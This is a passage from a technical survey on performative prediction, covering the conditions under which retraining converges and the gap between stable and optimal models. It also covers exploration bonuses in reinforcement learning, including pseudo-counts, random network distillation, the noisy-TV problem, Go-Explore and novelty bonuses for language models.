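With $a=0.5$ and a first prediction of 0, the predictions go 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. A prediction of 2 is stable because it causes outcomes that average 2. With $a=1.2$, the predictions go 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing. A stable prediction still exists, at −5, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.2, so retraining moves the predictions away from it.

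The 2020 theorem gives a general condition for convergence, which depends on three quantities. The loss is $m$-strongly convex if it curves upward in $\theta$ at least as sharply as $\tfrac m2\|\theta\|^2$ does. It is $L$-smooth if moving a data point by a distance $r$ changes the gradient of the loss by at most $Lr$. (The full statement also limits how fast the gradient changes with $\theta$, but the argument below doesn't need this.) The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

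$$W_1(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. By the theorem, retraining converges to a unique stable model if $\varepsilon<m/L$.

To see why, let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining produces from the data $\mathcal D(\theta)$, and compare it with $G(\theta')$. The average gradient at $G(\theta')$ over the data $\mathcal D(\theta')$ is zero, because $G(\theta')$ is the best model for those data. Switching to the data $\mathcal D(\theta)$ changes that gradient by at most $L\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. But strong convexity means that the gradient over $\mathcal D(\theta)$ grows by at least $m$ for every unit of distance from the best model for those data, which is $G(\theta)$. Therefore

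$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\frac{\varepsilon L}{m}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\rho=\varepsilon L/m$ is below 1, a round of retraining brings any two models closer together. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, which retraining approaches from any starting point. In our example $m$ and $L$ are both 1. If the outcomes keep the same spread and only their mean moves, $\varepsilon$ is the size of $a$, so the theorem gives the right answer for both $a=0.5$ and $a=1.2$.

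The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the outcomes are normally distributed and their standard deviation equals the size of the prediction. With $a=0.9$, the extra spread raises the sensitivity to about 1.1, so the theorem no longer guarantees convergence. Retraining still converges, because the best prediction depends only on the mean outcome.

### A stable model can be a poor choice

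Now keep $a=0.5$ and let the variance of the outcomes be $\theta^2$. Larger predictions make the outcomes more erratic. Retraining follows the same path to 2 as before, but the loss of a model on its own data is now

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta\mid\theta)=\tfrac12\big[\theta^2+(1-0.5\,\theta)^2\big].$$

The first term comes from the variance and the second from the gap between the prediction and the mean. At the stable model, $\theta=2$, the gap is zero and the loss is 2. The lowest possible loss is 0.4, at $\theta=0.4$. That model predicts 0.4 when the outcomes average 1.2, but its loss is lower because the outcomes vary little.

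Suppose a team starts with the optimal model and retrains it:

| Deployed model | Loss on the data it causes | Loss of the retrained model on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1.6 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| 1.8 | 1.625 | 1.62 |
| 2 (limit) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each retraining lowers the loss on the data the team has, and deploying the retrained model then raises it. A model can match the data it causes and still be a poor choice. A monitor that compares the model's predictions with the average outcome would raise an alert at the optimal model but not at the stable one, where the loss is five times as high.

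Stability is easier to verify than optimality, because it only requires retraining the model on its own data and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that verifying optimality requires knowing how every other model would do on the data it would cause. They add that finding the optimal model usually means exploring the whole distribution map.

An easier way to improve on a stable model is to split the population in half and deploy a slightly different model to each half. Lee and Zrnic (2026) analyse this method, among others, in *Partially Performative Prediction*. In our example, a team at the stable model could try 1.9 and 2.1. The losses would be about 1.81 and 2.21, so the loss rises by 2 for each unit of $\theta$, and the team should lower its prediction. Ordinary retraining finds a slope of zero at the same point. The test assumes the two halves don't affect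 each other, which would be false for drivers on the same roads. Repeating it leads to the optimal model if the loss on self-caused data is convex. That loss is convex here, but convexity of $\ell$ alone doesn't guarantee that it will be.

### When the response is too strong or too abrupt

Above the threshold, a better algorithm probably won't be enough. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when $\rho$ is even slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and researchers doubt that any efficient algorithm can do that. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. It concerns models with many parameters in a bounded range, so it doesn't contradict the ease of finding −5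 in the one-number example.

If outcomes respond abruptly to predictions, there may be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from 2020 in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. When outcomes are 1, retraining produces a model that predicts 1. This causes outcomes of 0, so the next model predicts 0, and retraining alternates between the two forever. Institutions create such jumps when they act on a cutoff. In Wisconsin, schools intervene when a pupil's predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

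Older data can help retraining settle. If the model with the cutoff trains on its whole history instead of only the latest batch, its predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on. They settle around one half, which is the optimal prediction but not a stable one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed more generally that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

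In the first example with $a=-1.2$, retraining on the latest data makes the predictions swing more and more widely between high and low. Averaging the last two batches makes them converge to 0.45. But when $a=1.2$, no fixed averaging of past batches makes them converge, because all the old data push the predictions in the same direction. So a replay buffer can stabilize a loop that overshoots, but not one that is self-reinforcing.

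Farina and Perdomo give a guarantee that holds for any distribution map, but it applies to a mixture of models. Regret is the difference between an algorithm's total loss over $N$ rounds and that of the best single model on the same data. If the algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than $N$, choosing at random among its $N$ models is approximately stable, with an error equal to the regret divided by $N$. Many standard algorithms, including some forms of gradient descent, have low regret.

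This is a weaker kind of settling than it sounds, because the model itself can keep diverging. If we train on the whole history with $a=1.2$, the prediction reaches about 17 after 1,000 rounds and is still rising. Yet the mixture is very nearly stable, because the average loss, leaving out random noise, is about 6.7, and no single model would have lowered it by more than about 0.02 on the same data.

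Neural networks don't generally have a strongly convex loss, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions rather than directly on its parameters. This makes sense because people react to predictions, and two networks with different weights can make the same ones. For general smooth losses, *SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of a point where the average gradient on the model's own data is zero, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on how sensitive the data are to the model. Such a point need not be a minimum, so a network that has stopped changing may not be the best model even for its own data.

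### What reinforcement learning already accounts for

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks as though it should have the same problem, since each policy changes the data. But its objective already scores each policy on the runs that the policy itself produces, so it aims at optimality. The policy affects the probability of a run only through its choices of action, so for a run $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

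$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. An agent can estimate it from its own runs without knowing $T$, and the gradient includes the effect of visiting different states. At the fork, for instance, the agent learns that going right more often leads to more visits to the room with the reward.

The formula assumes that the transition rule and the rewards stay the same when the policy changes. If pedestrians become bolder as self-driving cars become more cautious, the transition rule depends on the policy too. The gradient then has two more terms, one for the change in the transition rule and one for the change in the rewards. The agent can't calculate these terms from runs under a single policy, because those runs don't show how the environment would respond to a different one.

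*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the definitions of stability and optimality to this case. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it brings about, while an optimal policy gets the most reward after the environment has responded to it. If the environment doesn't respond, the two are the same.

Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the policy takes the first action with probability $p$, that action gives a reward of $0.5-kp$ and the second gives $0.5+kp$. With $k=0.2$, a policy that always takes the second action receives 0.5 per step and is stable, because both actions give the same reward at $p=0$. But a policy with $p=0.25$ receives an average of 0.525 per step, because taking the worse action a quarter of the time raises the reward for the better one.

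An agent that uses the ordinary policy gradient would move away from this better policy. At $p=0.25$ the two actions give rewards of 0.45 and 0.55, so the ordinary gradient with respect to $p$ is −0.1. Raising $p$ also changes the rewards, which adds $k(1-2p)=0.1$ to the gradient. The full gradient is therefore zero, as it should be at the best policy, but the agent uses only the −0.1 term.

Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty on uneven visits to states and actions. For 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the penalty's coefficient has to exceed about 2 million. If there are two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 4.9 million. Reward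 would therefore have almost no effect on a policy trained this way. The theorem shows that convergence is possible in principle, but it doesn't help in choosing a practical coefficient. The paper also tests smaller penalties in simulation.

With limited data, each retraining is an offline learning problem, because the only data about the new environment come from the policy that caused it. Mandal and colleagues therefore need an overlap assumption similar to the coverage conditions for offline learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to a class of environments with too many states to list. It also bounds how far the stable policy is from the optimal one.

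*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first algorithm that provably reaches a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction and then by the same amount in the opposite direction, lets the environment respond to each version, and measures the difference in value. Averaging many of these comparisons estimates the full gradient, including the two terms that the ordinary gradient leaves out. The algorithm also keeps every action's probability above a minimum, because the gradient can become infinite as a probability approaches zero.

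The method requires many trials. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of policies to evaluate by about 16, and each real-world evaluation means waiting for people to react. The guarantee also requires a randomness bonus in the objective large enough to outweigh the environment's response, and "optimal" means optimal for the objective with this bonus. Finally, every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum frequency. An agent that can choose never to enter the storeroom violates this condition, unless some episodes start there.

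### When part of the data ignores the model

In the basic framework, nothing but the deployed model changes the data. Lee and Zrnic add a part of the population that the model doesn't affect:

$$\mathcal D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t.$$

At time $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from an outside distribution $P_t$, which may change for its own reasons. Since only the remaining share responds to the model, the condition for retraining to keep up becomes weaker:

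$$\varepsilon<\frac{m}{(1-\alpha_{\min})L},$$

where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest outside share at any time. In the example with $a=1.2$, an outside share of more than one sixth is enough. If a quarter of the outcomes come from people who ignore the prediction and average 1, the overall mean is $1+0.9\,\theta$, and retraining converges to 10.

If $P_t$ keeps changing, the stable model moves and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total loss beyond what the successive stable models would have had. The bound is a constant multiple of the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well when the outside world changes slowly.

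Feedback can make a small outside change look large. Suppose the people who ignore the prediction, a quarter of the population, begin to average 1.1 instead of 1. The overall mean at first rises by only 0.025. The model then predicts slightly higher outcomes, which raises the outcomes of everyone else, and the loop settles only when the mean has risen by 0.25. Feedback causes nine tenths of that rise. Someone who saw only the data from before and after would greatly overestimate how much the world had changed independently of the model.

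Lee and Zrnic tested the theory on a credit-scoring dataset with 30,000 people. They fitted a normal distribution to 1,500 of the records and simulated applicants who alter some of their details to get a better score. Retraining did better when the outside group's share shrank quickly, provided that group changed at random in every round. If the group stayed the same, retraining did better when its share remained large. These results confirm the theory's predictions, but in a simulation that satisfies most of the theory's assumptions and in which Lee and Zrnic chose how applicants respond. They list relaxing the convexity and sensitivity assumptions as an open problem.

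### Recovering a signal under strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with feedback of any strength by making a more specific assumption about its form. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch each video, and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. For a video with features $x$, the average watch time after deploying the predictor $h$ is

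$$\mathbb E[Y\mid x]=c\,f^*(x)+a\,h(x).$$

The function $f^*$ is the stable signal, such as the video's quality, which doesn't depend on the model. The positive number $c$ is its strength and $a$ is the strength of the feedback. Hardt's method minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda h(x)^2$ on large predictions, which gives

$$h_{t+1}=\frac{c\,f^*+a\,h_t}{1+\lambda}.$$

This converges if $|a| < 1+\lambda$, and the limit is $c f^*/(1+\lambda-a)$. A large enough penalty therefore ensures convergence for any amount of positive feedback. The limit is a positive multiple of $f^*$, so it ranks the videos by quality.

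Suppose a good video has quality 3 and a poor one has quality 1, with $c=1$ and $a=2$. The first model ranks them in the wrong order, predicting 0 for the good video and 3 for the poor one. Without a penalty, the predictions become 3 and 7, then 9 and 15, then 21 and 31, so the error grows. With $\lambda=4$, they become 0.6 and 1.4 in the first round, then 0.84 and 0.76 in the second, which puts the good video ahead. They then approach 1 and 0.33.

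However, the model gets every watch time wrong. At the limit, people watch the good video for 5 minutes and the poor one for 1.67, five times as long as predicted. A monitor based on prediction errors would be misleading here, because the model still ranks the videos correctly. It would also be misleading in the earlier example, where the stable model predicted the outcomes correctly but was a poor choice.

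Hardt shows how to recover the stable model for the original, unpenalised loss. The good video's prediction changes by 0.6 in the first round and 0.24 in the second, a ratio of 0.4. Multiplying this ratio by $1+\lambda$ gives the feedback strength, $a = 2$, and the stable model is then $c f^*/(1-a)$. Estimating $a$ from three successive models shows whether a loop would settle without the penalty. But if the signal or the feedback is also changing, the ratio no longer isolates $a$.

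The stable model is useless in this example. It predicts −3 minutes for the good video and −1 for the poor one, which is impossible and reverses the ranking. This happens whenever $a$ is above 1, because $1-a$ is then negative. Anagnostides and colleagues warned that extra regularisation can remove the meaningful equilibria, but here the penalised solution is the meaningful one.

A second method rescales the predictor to a fixed overall size before each deployment. If $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the predictor and the stable signal, treated as vectors, and $f^*$ also has size 1, then

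$$\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2}\le\Big(\frac{a}{c+a}\Big)^t\tan\frac{\varphi_0}{2}.$$

This holds for any $a\ge0$, provided the first predictor doesn't point exactly opposite to the signal. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, the bound shrinks by 10% per round, and a predictor that starts at a right angle to the signal comes within 10 degrees of it in at most 24 rounds. Hardt extends the analysis to some other losses and to language models that train partly on their own text.

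Hardt's closing example is a click that depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality. If those are the weights in the formula, $a$ is 0.9 and retraining converges without a penalty. The penalty and the rescaling matter when $a$ is 1 or more, which means each extra minute of predicted watch time causes at least one extra minute of actual watching.

The ranking result also depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. Suppose promotion doesn't affect the good video's watch time but affects the poor one's with a strength of 4. With $\lambda=4$, the predictions converge to $3/5=0.6$ for the good video and $1/1=1$ for the poor one, so the poor video ranks above the good one. Hardt's formulas cover this case and show that retraining still converges, but no longer to the direction of the signal.

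Common support is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Under this assumption, deployment can change how often each kind of video appears in the data, but it cannot remove any kind completely. The proof needs this because it finds the best prediction for each $x$ separately. If a video's share of the data falls from 10% to 1%, its errors have less weight in the total loss, but the best prediction for it stays the same. At 0%, its errors have no weight, so any prediction for it fits the data equally well.

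Suppose the platform shows only the video with the highest prediction. In the example, that is the poor video, whose prediction falls from 3 towards 0.33. The good video's prediction starts at 0, and retraining has no data to correct it. If that prediction stays at 0, the platform never shows the good video, and the loop settles on the wrong ranking. The penalty doesn't help, because it too applies only to videos in the data.

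Common support is a weak requirement because the proof assumes unlimited data in every round. A video that the platform shows once in a million times satisfies it, but the platform might wait years for enough views to correct its prediction for that video. The proof also assumes a model flexible enough to fit the best prediction for every video. A simpler model has to trade errors on some videos against errors on others, so changing how often each video appears changes the fit. Hardt's guarantee for a linear model that takes one noisy gradient step per deployment requires the data to vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction of the feature space, whichever model the platform deploys.

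## Measuring novelty while an agent explores

A platform that never shows a video can't find out how good it is, and an agent that never enters a room can't find out what is inside. The usual remedy for an agent is an exploration bonus, which is an extra reward for doing something new. At each step the agent receives

$$r_t=r^{e}_t+\beta\,r^{i}_t,$$

where $r^e$ is the extrinsic reward from the task, $r^i$ is the intrinsic reward for novelty, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second. Training raises the total, so the agent seeks out whatever the bonus measures. If a detector in an alarm is fooled by static on a screen, the result is a false alarm. If the same detector supplies the bonus, the agent fills its training data with static.

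*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives an example of why random moves aren't enough. A corridor has a reward at the far end. At each step, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. If the corridor has 20 steps, an agent that moves at random needs about a million ($2^{20}$) episodes to reach the reward. An agent that prefers actions it hasn't yet tried needs about 20, because each failure rules out an action. Low coverability means efficient exploration is possible in principle, and bonuses are a practical way to attempt it.

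### Counts and pseudo-counts

The simplest bonus is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, including the current one. It is 1 at the first visit, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.1 at the hundredth. The typical error in an average of $N$ independent rewards shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so the bonus roughly measures how wrong the agent's estimate could still be.

A count-based bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state in its whole history, not on the share of its visits that went there. After 160 visits to the storeroom, the bonus there is 0.08, and it stays at 0.08 however many episodes the agent then spends elsewhere.

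Counting doesn't work on video games, because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some pixel. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a density model, which learns how probable each screen is from the screens seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability it gives a screen now, and $\rho'$ the probability it would give after training on that screen once more. If the model were simply counting $\hat N$ visits out of a total of $\hat n$, then

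$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}.$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

A new screen that resembles some earlier ones might have $\rho=0.002$ and $\rho'=0.003$. Its pseudo-count is then about 2, so the agent gets the same bonus as it would for a screen it had seen twice.

Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their policy alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real count, despite the changes in behaviour. It was only a fraction of the real count, so pseudo-counts are better for ranking states than for estimating how often the agent has visited them.

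The density model's learning rate determines which data the pseudo-count measures novelty against. Suppose the model moves a state's probability a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards 1 when the agent is in that state, and the same fraction towards 0 when it is elsewhere. If $\alpha=1/n$ at step $n$, this is ordinary counting over the whole history. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.01, the pseudo-count formula reduces to $\hat N=99\rho$, where $\rho$ is the model's probability for the state. A room that took up half the agent's time then has a pseudo-count of about 50, which falls to 2.4 after 300 steps elsewhere. Novelty is now measured against recent history, so the bonus for an abandoned room comes back. The theory requires the learning rate to decay, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out, and also requires that training on a screen never makes that screen less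 probable.

Arjovsky objects that the similarity a density model measures may be unrelated to reward. If the model generalises too much, a screen with an important new object looks familiar and earns only a small bonus. If it generalises too little, nearly every screen looks new again. Arjovsky would prefer to measure uncertainty about values directly, with a bonus just large enough to keep the agent from underestimating the best achievable value, but suggests this as a research direction without testing it.

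### Prediction errors

Another kind of bonus rewards surprise. The agent trains a network to predict the next observation, or some features of it, from the current observation and action, and the bonus is the squared prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with such a bonus as the only reward. In about three quarters of the games, one version scored higher than an agent that moved at random.

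When novelty is measured by prediction error, the implicit reference is whatever the network can currently predict. That depends on the agent's past data and on how much the network has learned from those data and since forgotten. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of a large error. Only the first is novelty, where the network has seen few similar examples. The other three are that the outcome is random, that the network lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and that training has failed to find the best fit.

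Random network distillation (RND) removes two of the other causes by changing what the network predicts. A target network $f$ has random weights that never change. A predictor $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation $o$ the agent meets, and the bonus is

$$\|\hat f(o)-f(o)\|^2.$$

The target's output is meaningless but fixed for each observation, and a predictor with the same architecture could reproduce it exactly. A large error therefore usually means that the predictor has trained on few similar observations. In a test with handwritten digits, the error on a rare digit fell with more training examples of that digit. The error measures novelty relative to the agent's past observations, probably weighted towards recent ones because the predictor can forget.

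As RND's predictor improves, it can become accurate even on observations it wasn't trained on, and the bonus then fades everywhere. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of RND's two serious drawbacks. The other is that the random target needs careful initialisation.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rewards hundreds of moves apart, was the standard test for these methods. Most published agents scored close to zero on it before 2016. An agent using pseudo-counts explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and two years later the best RND agent often found 22.

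### When noise looks new

A television showing static is the standard example of how a prediction-error bonus fails. The next image is always unpredictable, so the bonus never shrinks and the agent has no reason to leave. Burda and colleagues tested this in their study of curiosity, using a maze of nine rooms. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that changed its channel slowed learning drastically, although some runs still succeeded eventually.

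Agents can find noise in ordinary games too. Atari experiments often use "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the previous move. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for prediction errors went back and forth between two rooms because, with sticky actions, it could not predict whether one more step would cross the boundary. Its average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent and 2,497 for PPO without a bonus.

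*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares several bonuses on a 30-by-30 grid. Each square shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which is fixed in one half of the grid and random on every visit in the other. The agent trains a world model, a network that predicts the pattern from the square's position. The table gives the model's average error on the fixed half after 35,000 steps, over five runs. Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

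| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction errors learned nothing about the learnable half, because it stopped going there within the first few thousand steps. RND did barely better than guessing when its input was the pattern. Its target is deterministic, but every random pattern is new to the predictor, so the noisy half is new by RND's measure on every visit. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) draws a similar distinction between a television that flips among a few preset images and one that shows an endless series of new images. Some bonuses can trap an agent at the second television but not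 at the first.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the oldest remedy is to reward the agent when its prediction errors shrink. Static gives no reward on average because practice doesn't improve the agent's predictions of it. But the improvement from a single update is noisy, and in the grid an agent using this bonus did worse than one moving at random.

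Bhaskara and Wang started from a broader aim, which was to reward the total fall in error over everything the agent has visited so far. If these falls are added up over the whole of training without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel. Each visit then contributes

$$e_{\text{now}}(s,a)-e_{\text{final}}(s,a),$$

the error at the time of the visit minus the error that will remain when training ends. A second network, the critic, estimates the final error. This is easier than predicting the pattern, because the critic only has to learn how hard each square is. By step 400 its estimates for the noisy squares were within 5% of the true noise level. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 53% for RND given the position.

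Random moves do well in this small, open grid, so the ranking may not hold in larger environments. The poor result for visit counts is also hard to explain. RND given the position behaves much like a soft count, yet its error was less than half as large, so the problem may be how the count-based agent used the counts.

Another remedy is to ignore whatever the agent can't influence. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict which action led from one observation to the next, and measured novelty using that network's features. Pedestrians walking past a robot don't help predict the robot's actions, so the features tend to leave them out. This method fails if the agent holds the television's remote control, because its actions then change the screen.

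A novelty bonus that filters out noise can still reward states that aren't worth seeking, including dangerous ones. Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states may be rare in the agent's past data, and so earn a bonus, because they are difficult to reach.

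An agent may be attracted to noise if its bonus in some region stays high as it keeps visiting that region. Plotting the bonus against the number of visits for each region shows this.

### When the bonus runs out

A bonus that shrinks as it should can cause a different failure, which *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls detachment. In the paper's example, an agent starts every episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of that. The rest of the west maze would still earn a bonus, but the path to it no longer does, and the network has probably forgotten the way. The signs of detachment are that the agent gets a low bonus wherever it goes and has stopped finding new states, although an earlier policy had reached the edge of unexplored territory. Letting old bonuses grow back could repeat the cycle.

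A related problem, derailment, arises because agents usually explore by adding random moves to what they already do. If a route takes 100 exact moves and each has a 5% chance of being replaced by one that ruins the attempt, the agent completes the route in only 0.6% of attempts, so it rarely gets to explore from the far end.

Go-Explore, the method they proposed, keeps an archive of places to return to. It repeats four steps:

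1. Choose a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those with few visits.
2. Return to it without any random moves.
3. Explore from there.
4. Add any new states to the archive, and replace a stored route if the agent has found a better one.

A state counts as new if it falls into a cell the archive doesn't yet contain. In the first version, a cell was a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels, so similar screens shared a cell. Cells have to be coarse enough to keep the archive manageable but fine enough that the agent can still find new ones.

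*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice of cells matters. On Montezuma's Revenge, the final policy averaged about 44,000 points with cells made from shrunken images and 1.7 million with cells based on the agent's position, room, level and keys. Some of the gain came from a better rule for choosing cells, which the position information made possible.

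In a simulation where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves. An agent with a count bonus based on the same cells found none, although it trained for 50 times as many frames. Both methods used the same cells to identify new states, so the difference in results came from how they used that information. But Go-Explore returned to states by reloading a saved copy of the simulator, which a real robot can't do, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the archive from the benefit of reloading. Another version uses a trained policy to return to states, and this made exploration more efficient in the Atari games.

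Like a count, an archive uses the agent's whole history as its reference, but it also stores a way to return to the states in it. This gives some protection against a third failure, in which a state is familiar by its count but the policy can no longer handle it. This can happen with the storeroom if the agent learns with PPO.

*Never Give Up* deals with this by measuring novelty within each episode. The agent stores the features of every state it meets and empties this memory when the episode ends. A state it has visited thousands of times in earlier episodes can therefore earn as much as one it has never seen. The full bonus also includes novelty over the agent's lifetime:

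$$r^i=r^{\text{episode}}\cdot\min\{\max\{\alpha,1\},5\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a rescaled RND error. Lifetime novelty can multiply the episodic bonus by up to 5 but can't reduce it, so the agent always earns a bonus for returning to places it visited in earlier episodes. Since this bonus never disappears, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained one network to represent several policies with different values of $\beta$, including one with $\beta=0$ that is trained only on the game's reward.

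In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) found that episode novelty was most effective when episodes shared little structure and lifetime novelty when they shared more, and that combining the two was more robust. If every episode has a new map, almost every state is new by a lifetime count, so the agent gets much the same bonus for walking in circles as for making progress. If the map never changes, an episode bonus rewards the agent for visiting the same rooms again in each episode.

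Regular visits to a state let the policy train on it, but none of these bonuses measures whether the policy still performs well there. One can test this by starting some episodes in states the agent no longer visits and comparing its reward with what it used to earn there.

### Novelty to an observer who learns

In evolutionary computing, researchers have used novelty itself as the goal. Novelty search scores an event by its distance from the nearest earlier event, measured on hand-chosen features such as where a robot ends up. Novelty is again judged against the history, but the choice of features determines what counts as different. Go-Explore's archive resembles MAP-Elites, a related method that keeps the best example of each type of behaviour.

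Distance from the past doesn't distinguish a discovery from a random scribble. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second requirement. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs or versions of an agent. An observer studies them and learns to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's loss on artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The series is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

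$$\mathbb E[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)].$$

So an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. The series is learnable if more history always helps, which means that for all $t<t'<T$,

$$\mathbb E[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable. To check this on a finite run, one can save the observer at several points and test each version on later artifacts. Suppose the losses are:

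| Observer's last lesson | Artifact 10 | Artifact 20 | Artifact 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Artifact 9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The losses increase along each row, which indicates novelty, and decrease down each column, which indicates learnability. The table can't show that either pattern will continue, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time limit.

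Ordinary static fails the test of novelty rather than the test of learnability, because an observer can learn that every image is equally likely, and after that the loss stays level. A prediction-error bonus still treats static as new because it measures the size of the error, not whether the error grows. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise fails the test of learnability, because each switch surprises the observer and earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

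Whether something is novel or learnable depends on the observer. In the paper's example, aircraft designs are novel to a mouse, but it can't learn from them. An engineering student finds them novel and can learn from them, while an alien expert could understand them but would find nothing new. Forgetting also affects learnability. Someone who reads mathematics articles in order of difficulty but forgets what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder, so having read more articles no longer helps.

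This definition doesn't apply directly to an exploration bonus. Hughes and colleagues require an observer that doesn't intervene in the system, but the network that computes the bonus does, because its errors determine where the agent goes next. Applying the definition to an exploring agent requires a separate observer whose losses never enter the agent's reward.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

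Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model repeat the approaches that already work, and since 2025 researchers have tried to counter this with novelty bonuses. Counting how often each full answer has appeared helps little, because nearly every long answer is unique. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several alternatives. Some researchers count only final answers, so two different proofs of the same result count as a repeat. Others apply RND, or compare meanings using embeddings, vectors that represent a text's content.

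*CDE* (2025) calls a text novel if the model itself found it improbable. Its bonus for a response of $T$ tokens to a prompt $q$ is based on the negative average log-probability,

$$B=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}).$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9, $B$ is 0.11 nats, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. $B$ measures novelty relative to the current policy, so a style of reasoning that the model used for weeks and then dropped counts as new again. To keep the model from giving up quality for novelty, *CDE* caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a wrong answer gets no bonus.

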